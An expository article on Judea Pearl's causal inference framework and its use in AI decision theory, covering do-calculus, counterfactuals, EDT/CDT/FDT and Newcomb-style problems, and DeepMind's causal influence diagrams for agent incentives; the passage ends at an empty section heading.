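# Judea Pearl's Causality (2000) and its influence on AI decision theory

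## Pearl's book: causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals (2000 to 2009)

*Causality* (2000; second edition 2009), by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains how to write causal claims mathematically and work out effects from data. The book centres on the distinction between what one learns about Y from seeing that X has happened and what happens to Y if one makes X happen. Ordinary probability theory has a notation for the first, the conditional probability P(y | x), but none for the second.

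People easily confuse observing an event with bringing it about. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, gives two plausible premises, that a neighbour's roof gets wet whenever one's own does and that hosing one's own roof will wet it. Taken literally, they imply that hosing one's own roof wets the neighbour's. Pearl uses the puzzle to argue for probabilities, which tolerate exceptions, but the problem is also causal, because rain wets both roofs while a hose wets only one.

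Two lines of AI research later used Pearl's rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, applied it to the output of a computation rather than to a physical act, as Pearl had. Researchers at Google DeepMind added decisions and goals to Pearl's graphs to predict what an AI system will try to influence.

### Models, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that computes it from its direct causes and an outside random term:

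X_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of X_i, and u_i for everything the model leaves out. The matching causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which can be changed without altering the others. An intervention, written do(X = x), therefore sets X to x by deleting the equation that normally determines X and keeping the rest. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Pouring in kerosene and lighting a match sets the flame regardless of the gas, which affects how the meat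 cooks but doesn't change the gas level.

The deletion predates Pearl's work. The economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold deleted equations in 1960 to simulate price fixing, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave the operation its graphical form in the early 1990s. Pearl built a general calculus on it in his book.

Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of the rule. A gene inclines people to chew gum and makes them likely to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection. Yudkowsky supplies the death rates for people with and without the gene. To calculate overall rates, we also assume that half of all people chew gum, and that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene.

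| | Death rate with the gene | Death rate without the gene | Death rate seen in the group | Death rate if everyone did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% | 80.9% | 48.5% |
| Do not chew | 99% | 11% | 19.8% | 55% |

The third column of figures comes from conditioning, that is, from looking only at the people who in fact chew or do not:

P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

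P(death | no gum) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

For the last column one deletes the equation for chewing. Genes no longer influence who chews, so the share of carriers is 50%, as in the whole population, whichever way one sets the gum:

P(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

P(death | do(no gum)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

The probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor P(x_i | pa_i) for each variable. An intervention removes the factor for the variable it sets and keeps the rest.

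The two columns correspond to two theories of rational choice. Both weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act, using P(y | x), and recommends the act that would be the best news. In its simplest form it recommends against chewing gum, because a chewer probably has the gene. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an intervention, using P(y | do(x)), and recommends the act with the best effects, which is chewing.

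### Confounding and the back door

The gene is a confounder, a common cause of chewing and death that makes them correlated beyond any effect chewing has. It also produces Simpson's paradox, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, define as an association that holds in a whole population and reverses in every subpopulation. Gum chewers have a higher death rate than non-chewers overall, but a lower one among both carriers and non-carriers of the gene.

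Pearl's sixth chapter discusses a medical example of Simpson's paradox, and Vaniver's LessWrong post *Causality a chapter by chapter review* repeats the figures. Among 80 patients, 50% of those who take a drug recover, compared with 40% of those who do not. But the recovery rate among men is 60% with the drug and 70% without it, and among women it is 20% with the drug and 30% without it. The drug looks helpful overall because men are more likely both to take it and to recover. There are 40 patients of each sex, so weighting the sexes equally gives a recovery rate of 40% with the drug and 50% without it, which means the drug does harm.

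The subgroup figures are not always the right ones to act on. If the "gene" in the gum table were instead an infection caused by chewing, every observed number could stay the same, but the arrow would run from gum to infection. Giving people gum would then raise their death rate from 19.8% to 80.9%, and splitting the data by infection would hide most of the harm. Choosing which column to act on therefore requires a judgement about the direction of the arrow, which cannot be determined from the table alone.

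Pearl's back-door criterion turns this judgement into a test. It relies on d-separation, a way of reading independences off a graph. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl 2014) explains d-separation with the example of a wet pavement. The season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement. Holding the season fixed blocks the path between rain and sprinkler that runs through it, and holding the middle variable of a chain fixed blocks the chain. By contrast, a "collider", a variable where two arrows meet, blocks a path until one learns its value or the value of one of its effects. For example, someone who finds the pavement slippery and learns that the sprinkler was off will think rain more likely.

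A set of variables Z meets the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if no member of Z is an effect of X, and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. One can then compute the effect from passive observation:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The last column of the table uses this calculation, with the gene as Z. Adjusting for every available variable can violate the criterion, because holding a collider fixed can open a closed path.

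### The front door and the do-calculus

Sometimes nobody can measure the confounder. Pearl's front-door formula covers certain cases of this kind, and the book illustrates it with the theory that a hidden genotype explains the link between smoking and cancer. The formula needs a measured variable Z that carries the whole effect of X on Y. Nothing may confound X with Z, and X must block every back-door path from Z to Y. Then

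P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The formula combines two effects. P(z | x) gives the effect of X on Z, which is unconfounded, and the inner sum gives the effect of Z on Y, adjusting for X as the back-door variable. Suppose no test for the gum gene exists, but gum protects only by increasing saliva flow, which doctors can measure and which the gene affects only through chewing. If the data include both chewers and non-chewers at each level of saliva flow, the formula gives the same 48.5% and 55% without data on the gene.

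Both formulas follow from the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain an intervention. To check whether a rule applies, one erases certain arrows from the graph and looks for open paths.

1. One may add or drop an observation if, once the arrows into the variables already set by intervention are gone, it tells nothing further about the outcome.
2. One may exchange doing for seeing if no open back-door path links the variable to the outcome. The test is to erase the arrows out of the variable and see whether any connection survives.
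3. One may add or drop an action if it has no way of affecting the outcome. Here one erases the arrows into the variable, with an extra proviso where one has also observed some effect of the action.

In the gum case, splitting P(death | do(chew)) by gene gives the sum, over the values of the gene, of P(death | do(chew), gene) × P(gene | do(chew)). Given the gene, no back door remains, so rule 2 lets us replace the first factor with P(death | chew, gene). Chewing does not change anyone's genes, so rule 3 lets us replace the second with P(gene). The result is the back-door formula.

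The book left open whether the three rules could derive every effect that a graph and observational data determine. In 2006 Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, and separately Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that they can. When the rules can't derive an effect, as when neither the gene nor saliva is measured, one needs an experiment or a further assumption.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened in a given case had some variable been different. It differs from a prediction about an intervention because one already knows something about how the case turned out. Pearl computes it in three steps:

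1. Update the probabilities of the outside random terms on what one observed.
2. Delete the equation for the variable in question and set it to the hypothetical value.
3. Compute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the order matters. The observations come from the actual world, where nobody intervened, so they must be taken into account before the deletion.

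Whether gum would have saved a non-chewer who died is a counterfactual question. Her death raises the probability that she carried the gene from 10% to 50%, because carriers account for 0.099 of the 0.198 probability that a non-chewer dies. The table gives only the death rate in each group, not which individuals gum would save, so many sets of equations fit it. Depending on the equations, the chance that she would have lived had she chewed is between about 19% and 56%. If gum never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the chance is the lower figure. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires only the graph and the probabilities, but answering a counterfactual about one person generally requires the equations themselves.

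Alexander Balke and Pearl's twin-network method handles counterfactual questions by joining two copies of the causal graph, one actual and one hypothetical, through shared random terms. The probability of necessity is the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. Suppose a man exposed to asbestos has lung cancer, and 11% of exposed people like him develop the disease, compared with 6% of unexposed people like him. The probability that he would not have developed it without the exposure is then between 45% and 100%.

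### Inferring the graph from data

Everything so far takes the graph as given. In the book's second chapter, Pearl examines how much of it one can recover from observations alone. Pearl and Thomas Verma's IC algorithm (for "inductive causation") first joins each pair of variables with a line unless some set of other variables makes them independent. Next it finds triples in which A and B are both joined to C but not to each other. If C was not in the set that made A and B independent, C must be a collider, so the algorithm turns both lines into arrows pointing into C. Finally, it directs any remaining lines it can without creating a cycle or a new collider of this type.

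Spirtes and Glymour's PC algorithm follows the same logic but takes less computation. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes lines as it finds independences, testing small conditioning sets before large ones.

Both algorithms assume that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes (the Markov condition). In their basic form, they also assume that no common cause has gone unmeasured. Finally, they assume that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from a coincidental cancellation, a condition that Pearl calls stability and Spirtes and colleagues call faithfulness. Vaniver repeats Pearl's illustration that a photograph of one chair might actually show two, with the front one exactly hiding the other, but a small move of the camera would reveal the second. Exact cancellation is similarly improbable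 but possible. With finite samples, the algorithms must also decide from noisy data whether two variables are independent.

Even with perfect data, many lines stay undirected because different graphs can imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs do so exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders between unconnected variables. Data therefore cannot distinguish A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C from one another, but can distinguish them from A → B ← C. In the gum example, gene, gum and death all depend on one another whatever one holds fixed, so the algorithms draw three lines and direct none of them. Six graphs remain possible, including the one on which gum helps and the one on which it kills. Knowledge of time order or experiments can help choose between such graphs. If the variables are continuous, assumptions about the equations can also help.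 Linear relations with noise that does not follow the bell curve are enough to fix every arrow, provided that no common cause is hidden.

### Pearl on evidential decision theory

Pearl (2013), in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, the online edition of the book's fourth chapter, argues that causal models serve mainly to evaluate new actions that nobody foresaw when building the model. Section 4.1.1, "Actions, Acts, and Probabilities", applies this to decision theory. By Vaniver's account, Pearl treats an act as an event seen from outside, a reaction to the environment and therefore evidence about it, and an action as an option under deliberation. Because the action has not happened yet, the person deliberating cannot use it as evidence. Pearl dismisses EDT for ignoring this distinction. Under EDT, commuters should not hurry to work, since hurrying makes it more probable that they have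 overslept. Pearl attributes the controversy over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of one's choice, to the same confusion.

Two decades later, Pearl (2021) wrote more bluntly in *Causation and Decision Theory* that causal inference research "has settled this debate" by defining the probability of outcomes under an action through structural causal models. The two-page note gives three examples of what goes wrong with conditioning: patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms, and doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women but not to patients of undisclosed gender.

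The examples are sound, but none of them involves a predictor. They show that naive conditioning leads to bad decisions when there is an ordinary common cause, which few defenders of EDT would deny. A definition of do(x) does not resolve the dispute in Newcomb's problem, which is over whether someone whose choice another party has modelled should reason as if that choice were cut off from its causes.

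Defenders of EDT can also reply by conditioning on more information. On Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", a person with the gum gene would notice an urge to chew, and once one has taken that urge into account, chewing gives no further evidence about the gene. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, observes that such versions of EDT in effect hold the confounders fixed and so imitate CDT, but argues that they fail to match CDT in some cases without any Newcomb-like structure, where the best act has no influence on the desired outcome.

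The philosopher Franz Huber goes further and denies that intervening and conditioning are rivals at all. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, points out that someone who intervenes knows more than that X = x is true. They know that X = x has been *made* true, with the background circumstances whatever they were before. Conditioning on this total evidence means conditioning on x together with each possible setting u of the model's outside variables, then averaging by the settings' original probabilities:

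P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

If this is right, CDT is a careful form of EDT. The identity has a problem in deterministic models, where the outside variables already fix the value of X and conditioning on any other value means dividing by zero. Huber acknowledges that such probabilities can be undefined and assumes that the usual precautions apply. Averaging over only the direct causes of X, as in the gum calculation, often avoids the problem but requires knowing what those causes are. Huber has a good case that the formula of EDT can accommodate interventions, but the description of the evidence must then include causal knowledge, which both Pearl's critics and his supporters still have to supply.

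### The dispute with the potential-outcomes school

Many statisticians and economists estimate the same effects without graphs. In the framework that Jerzy Neyman began and Donald Rubin developed, each person has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and researchers can observe at most one of them. To compare chewers with non-chewers, an analyst assumes that, among people with the same gene, who chews is independent of both potential outcomes. Pearl holds that the two frameworks are logically equivalent, but that most people can say whether one thing causes another, while few can judge independence assumptions about quantities nobody observes. Pearl also objected to Rubin's advice to adjust, as a rule, for everything measured before treatment, because some of those variables can be colliders. Rubin regarded such cases as contrived and thought that graphs distract from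 the design of a study, above all from how people came to receive the treatment. In a 2020 comparison of the frameworks, the economist Guido Imbens granted that graphs display assumptions clearly, but found few convincing applications in economics. Imbens argued that potential outcomes better suit the way economists work, since they often rely on assumptions that a plain graph does not show, such as that an incentive never makes anyone less likely to take the treatment. Pearl's approach is strongest where many variables interact and the question is what to adjust for, while Rubin and Imbens's is strongest where the argument rests on a single well-understood source of variation, such as a lottery.

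## Timeless and functional decision theory: intervening on a computation (from 2009)

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing, or left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains.

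In a causal graph of the problem, the chooser's state of mind at the time of the prediction is a common cause, with arrows to both the prediction and the act. CDT evaluates do(act), which deletes the arrow into the act just as it deleted the arrow from gene to gum. The probability that box B is full, p, is then the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p on average and two-boxing $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever p is, and a predictor who can follow this reasoning leaves box B empty. EDT keeps the correlation between act and prediction, so it recommends one-boxing, and an agent who follows it usually gets the $1,000,000.

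Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that one-boxing is the same mistake as avoiding gum. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the cases differ, because a follower of CDT who can bind herself before the predictor examines her will bind herself to take one box, which causes the predictor to fill it, but has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum.

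### Which node stands for the choice

Pearl's rule specifies how to set a variable, but not which variable represents the chooser's own decision. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists three candidates. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the table, the other player runs the same algorithm as the chooser but has no physical connection to the chooser.

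| Node that one sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy |
|---|---|---|
| The physical act | Two boxes | Defect |
| The physical state of one's brain or circuits | One box | Defect |
| The output of one's algorithm | One box | Cooperate |

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a two-boxer since 1976, later defended one-boxing with an argument close to the middle row. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, starts from graphs that match Pearl's once the arrows into the act are removed, and adds a node for the decision itself, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. If this state of mind already exists when the predictor makes her forecast, it causes both the forecast and the act, and ordinary causal reasoning favours deciding on one box. The case of a gene for smoking is different because the common cause is the gene, not the decision.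 Everything in Spohn's graph is a physical event, so the proposal stays within Pearl's framework. It implies, however, that a person who first hears of the game while standing before the boxes must have been committed to one-boxing all along, which Spohn concedes may be the weak part of the account.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky chose to intervene on the algorithm's output, which required two additions to Pearl's graphs. The first is a node for the unknown result of a computation. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they finish. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor but has not done the multiplication. She knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and gives each a 50% probability.

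Under Pearl's Markov condition, any correlation between the two screens must come from something in the graph. The machines share physical causes, such as the factory that made them. But the observer has already examined everything about the machines that the factory could have influenced, so on a graph with only physical nodes, the screens should now be independent. She would then have to assign a 25% probability to the screen in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. Yet she is almost certain that the screens will match. With two dice rolls, by contrast, once she has seen everything that goes into them, learning one result gives her no more information about the other.

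Yudkowsky restores the Markov condition by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each calculator's screen. Unlike the usual node, this one represents the observer's ignorance of the product, since the product itself could not have been different. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the node. Yudkowsky says he does not believe that abstract numbers act on calculators, only that uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause.

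The second addition represents the agent's own decision as a node of this kind. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person running on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills box B accordingly. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Both run the same computation, so a single node represents its output, with an arrow to each choice. Timeless decision theory (TDT) sets this node to each possible output in turn, calculates the expected utility, and returns the best output. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box and box B is full, so TDT recommends one-boxing. CDT instead requires Andy to imagine that the same computation gives one answer at 7 a.m. and another at 8, which Yudkowsky compares to imagining that 678 × 987 has different values in Mongolia and on Neptune.

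TDT still recommends chewing the gum. The gene influences which computation a person runs, but supposing that the computation had a different output does not change who has the gene.

Yudkowsky admits that Pearl's graphs fit mathematical uncertainty poorly. Each link in a causal chain can add something unpredictable, whereas the first step in a chain of proofs determines all the others. When a predictor only approximates the agent's reasoning, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and calls the argument for doing so "somewhat ad-hoc".

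### Functional decision theory

TDT's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), asks which output of one's decision function would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put it beside its rivals in three equations. P is the agent's probabilities, G her graph, x what she has observed and V the value of the outcome. Each theory picks the a that gives V the highest expected value, E:

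EDT(P, x) = argmax_a E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

On the right of the last equation, FDT(P, G, x) names a variable in the agent's own model, standing for an output she has not yet worked out. Stephen Kleene proved that programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so this self-reference causes no problem. The do-operator is Pearl's, but the graph now has to include logical connections as well as causal ones.

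Yudkowsky and Soares call the wider relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things that would both differ if the output of a shared function differed, whether or not one causes the other. For example, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo have this relation if they are working on the same sum. Both happening to be pink is not enough, because replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

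With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the FDT calculation for Newcomb's problem is:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT reaches the same figures by conditioning, although the paper once misprints the first as $999,000.

EDT and FDT disagree in a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. After the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because the termites do not depend on what she does or on what her decision function returns. The tickle defence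 does not help EDT here, since paying would still be evidence that the house has no termites even if she understood her own motives perfectly.

Another case counts against CDT. Death, a perfect predictor, will wait for a traveller in whichever of two cities she chooses. She values escape at $1,000,000, and for $1 she can buy a truly random coin that would give her a 50% chance of it. CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one of the cities seems to offer a 50% chance or better without the coin. It therefore recommends keeping the dollar, even though she knows that she will die without the coin.

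### Observations and the transparent boxes

The equations also differ in that CDT conditions on the observation x, while FDT uses x to select which node to set. This difference matters in Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. If the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT condition on that fact, compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone, and recommend taking both.

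FDT has one node for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. Facing a full box, she sets only the node for full boxes. If she would take both boxes on finding B empty, the values are:

One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent takes one box and leaves $1,000 that she can see. The calculation includes $1,000 terms from situations in which box B is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

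Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparison with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once the man is safe, paying gains him nothing, yet many people think he should pay. The transparent-box problem has the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt intuitions that favour paying the driver but taking both boxes. They also observe that people who follow CDT or EDT would gladly commit to one-boxing beforehand. A two-boxer can reply that this shows the value of having made a commitment but gives no reason to act as if one had made it.

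### The missing theory of logical structure

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl gave a compelling account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and that no comparable account exists for subjunctive dependence. Their equation takes the graph as given. They call inferring the logical part of that graph from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT and leave open whether anyone can solve it within Pearl's framework.

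Pearl's interventions describe possible events, such as lighting a grill with kerosene. Intervening on a computation is harder because a fixed function has only one output for a given input, so supposing any other output means supposing something impossible. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Arithmetic also does not divide into separate mechanisms as Pearl's models do, since nobody can change the value of 678 × 987 without changing the rest of multiplication.

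The agent could try to avoid this problem by asking what would happen if she used a different function, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor is forecasting the function she actually uses, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Their argument works for a copy on the far side of the universe, but it is weaker for a predictor who examines the agent, because a different function in her head would then change the prediction by ordinary causation, as in Spohn's graph.

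They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians do this only while the question is open, whereas an agent who understands FDT can be nearly certain of her own output. Yudkowsky's earlier answer was that she does not know her output as a logical fact while further thought might change it. That may justify supposing a different output, but it gives no rule for working out what else would be true.

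The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, presses this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If the agent supposes a false output as one would in a proof by contradiction, anything follows, including that box B is both empty and full. If she instead remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her beliefs violate the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether she should hold her outputs for other problems fixed when she supposes a different output for one problem. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one situation because of its benefits in another.

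Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor would have responded, and that people do this well enough. Their reply is plausible for exact copies and careful simulations, but a general theory, or a program that follows it, needs a rule for the other cases.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean. *Timeless Decision Theory* offers a partial reply. If each of two results implies the other, a single node can stand for both. The foreign screen can therefore depend on the same node as ours through a different equation, and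 nobody has to decide whether the algorithms are "really" the same. This does not resolve MacAskill's further worry that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might then happen to match the agent's algorithm, and FDT would require her to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

### Bombs, blackmail and what counts as winning

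MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. The agent sees a bomb in Left, along with a note explaining that the predictor expected her to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again. FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death. MacAskill argues that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should take the better one.

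Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of one-boxing with transparent boxes also applies here. An agent who always takes Right loses $100 each time, while one who always takes Left dies once in a trillion trillion cases. Unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶, she does better on average if she is disposed to take Left. The calculation is correct, but it compares dispositions before the predictor has acted, whereas MacAskill is asking what to do once the bomb is visible. Anyone who thinks a theory of choice should answer MacAskill's question has good reason to reject FDT on this case alone.

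Blackmail raises the same issue. FDT recommends refusing to pay even after a threat has arrived, since blackmailers who can predict a refusal seldom make threats. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends it. Above an error rate of 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. Schwarz considers it insane to accept ruin when a small payment would prevent it, and suggests instead building agents that follow CDT but have enough pride to prefer exposure to paying. Such pride would not help in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises.

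Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to lose by its own standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing, even miserably. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. People who follow CDT avoid the misery. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's own behaviour in the dilemma, and could exclude this one because the father's act matters too. But the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, one of their main examples, also depends on what somebody else does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge having no precise definition of fairness.

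This dispute persists partly because there is no agreed measure of success. Among people who see a full transparent box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more, but those who follow FDT see full boxes far more often. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes measuring the average utility that would result if a policy maker set everyone's decision theory, for example through education. This measure uses only Pearl's tools. Sjölander's model has a variable for the decision theory a person follows, with an arrow to the act and possibly another to the prediction. This variable resembles the decision-rule node of a mechanised causal graph, in which each variable has an extra parent node for the rule that determines it.

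Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises when the policy maker sets everyone's theory to CDT instead of EDT. Assume that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. CDT then does better only if

Δ < x / z

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With the usual prizes, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point. If the prediction depends on a person's theory only through the act it recommends, every theory that always one-boxes does as well as EDT, which would include FDT.

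Sjölander's model helps with two more of MacAskill's objections. Suppose the predictor goes by nationality, knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, which MacAskill thinks undermines the reason for wanting the theory. But this predictor would not respond to a change in people's reasoning, so Δ is zero and two-boxing earns more. MacAskill also finds it implausible that FDT's advice should switch as a simple physical process gradually becomes a predictor. In the model, the influence on the prediction can grow smoothly while the better choice changes at a threshold, as happens in any theory that compares expected values. FDT can't use this answer until it has a way to measure degrees of subjunctive dependence.

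Sjölander needs no logical counterfactuals because a person really could follow a different decision theory. However, the model is about a policy maker's choice of which decision theory people should follow. A defender of CDT can therefore accept the result, favour teaching children to one-box, and still hold that an adult facing the boxes should take both.

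## DeepMind's causal influence diagrams: reading an agent's incentives from a graph (from 2019)

CDT and FDT are theories of how an agent should choose. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and their collaborators began to use Pearl's graphs for prediction instead. They ask which variables an AI system would benefit from observing, and which it would benefit from influencing, given its goal and surroundings. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that we can often answer this without fully understanding how the system works inside.

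### From influence diagrams to causal models

DeepMind's researchers use the causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and utility. It descends from the influence diagrams that Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

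Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that an ordinary influence diagram shows the effects of decisions but not of interventions on other variables. The statistician Philip Dawid filled this gap in 2002 by combining influence diagrams with Pearl's interventions and equations. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, built on the same combination but used it to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems rather than to give advice.

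To support counterfactuals, a CID needs equations and exogenous random terms, as in a structural causal model. Every variable has an equation except the decision. The agent supplies that equation by choosing a policy, a rule that maps its observations to an action. With the policy in place, the CID is an ordinary structural causal model, and Pearl's definitions apply unchanged. Because the decision is an event in the world, CIDs, unlike FDT, need no logical counterfactuals.

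### Four kinds of incentive

The 2019 paper defined an incentive to observe a variable and an incentive to intervene on it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that these definitions include things an agent cannot bring about. Under them, a chess program would always have an incentive to intervene on its opponent's immediate resignation. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) therefore kept the two older concepts under their usual names, value of information and value of control, and added two that account for the agent's limits.

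| Concept | A variable X has it if | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could achieve a higher expected utility by seeing X before it decides | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X is still d-connected to a utility node that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
| Value of control | The agent could achieve a higher expected utility if it also chose the equation for X | A directed path runs from X to the utility in the pruned graph |
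| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision | A directed path runs from X to the decision in the pruned graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision affects expected utility by way of X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility |

"D-connected" means not d-separated. The pruned graph omits arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help. An observation cannot help if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision affects. In the 2019 paper's example, an app recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the steps. The estimate adds nothing to the count, so the pruned graph omits its arrow. The user's true physical activity has value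 of information, although the app cannot observe it.

A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information, or the reverse. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences her education, and her education determines her grade. Gender has no effect on grades. An accurate predictor will use the school, so changing a student's race would change her predicted grade through the school she attended. Race therefore has a response incentive, even though it isn't an input to the predictor. It has no value of information because knowing it wouldn't improve a prediction that already uses the school. If the university removes the school from the inputs, race loses its response incentive but gains value of information. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually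 unfair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would change the decision, exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. In other settings a response incentive is desirable, as when a system should react to its off switch.

All four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if no model with the graph has an incentive that the test rules out. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph alone can exclude. If a test does not rule out an incentive, at least one set of equations for that graph produces it, but the actual equations may not, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing one.

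The theorems cover graphs with one decision and assume optimal policies. Chris van Merwijk and colleagues later extended the test for value of information to graphs with several decisions, provided that the agent never forgets information that is still useful. Carey reports that no complete test exists for agents that do forget such information.

### Clicks and opinions

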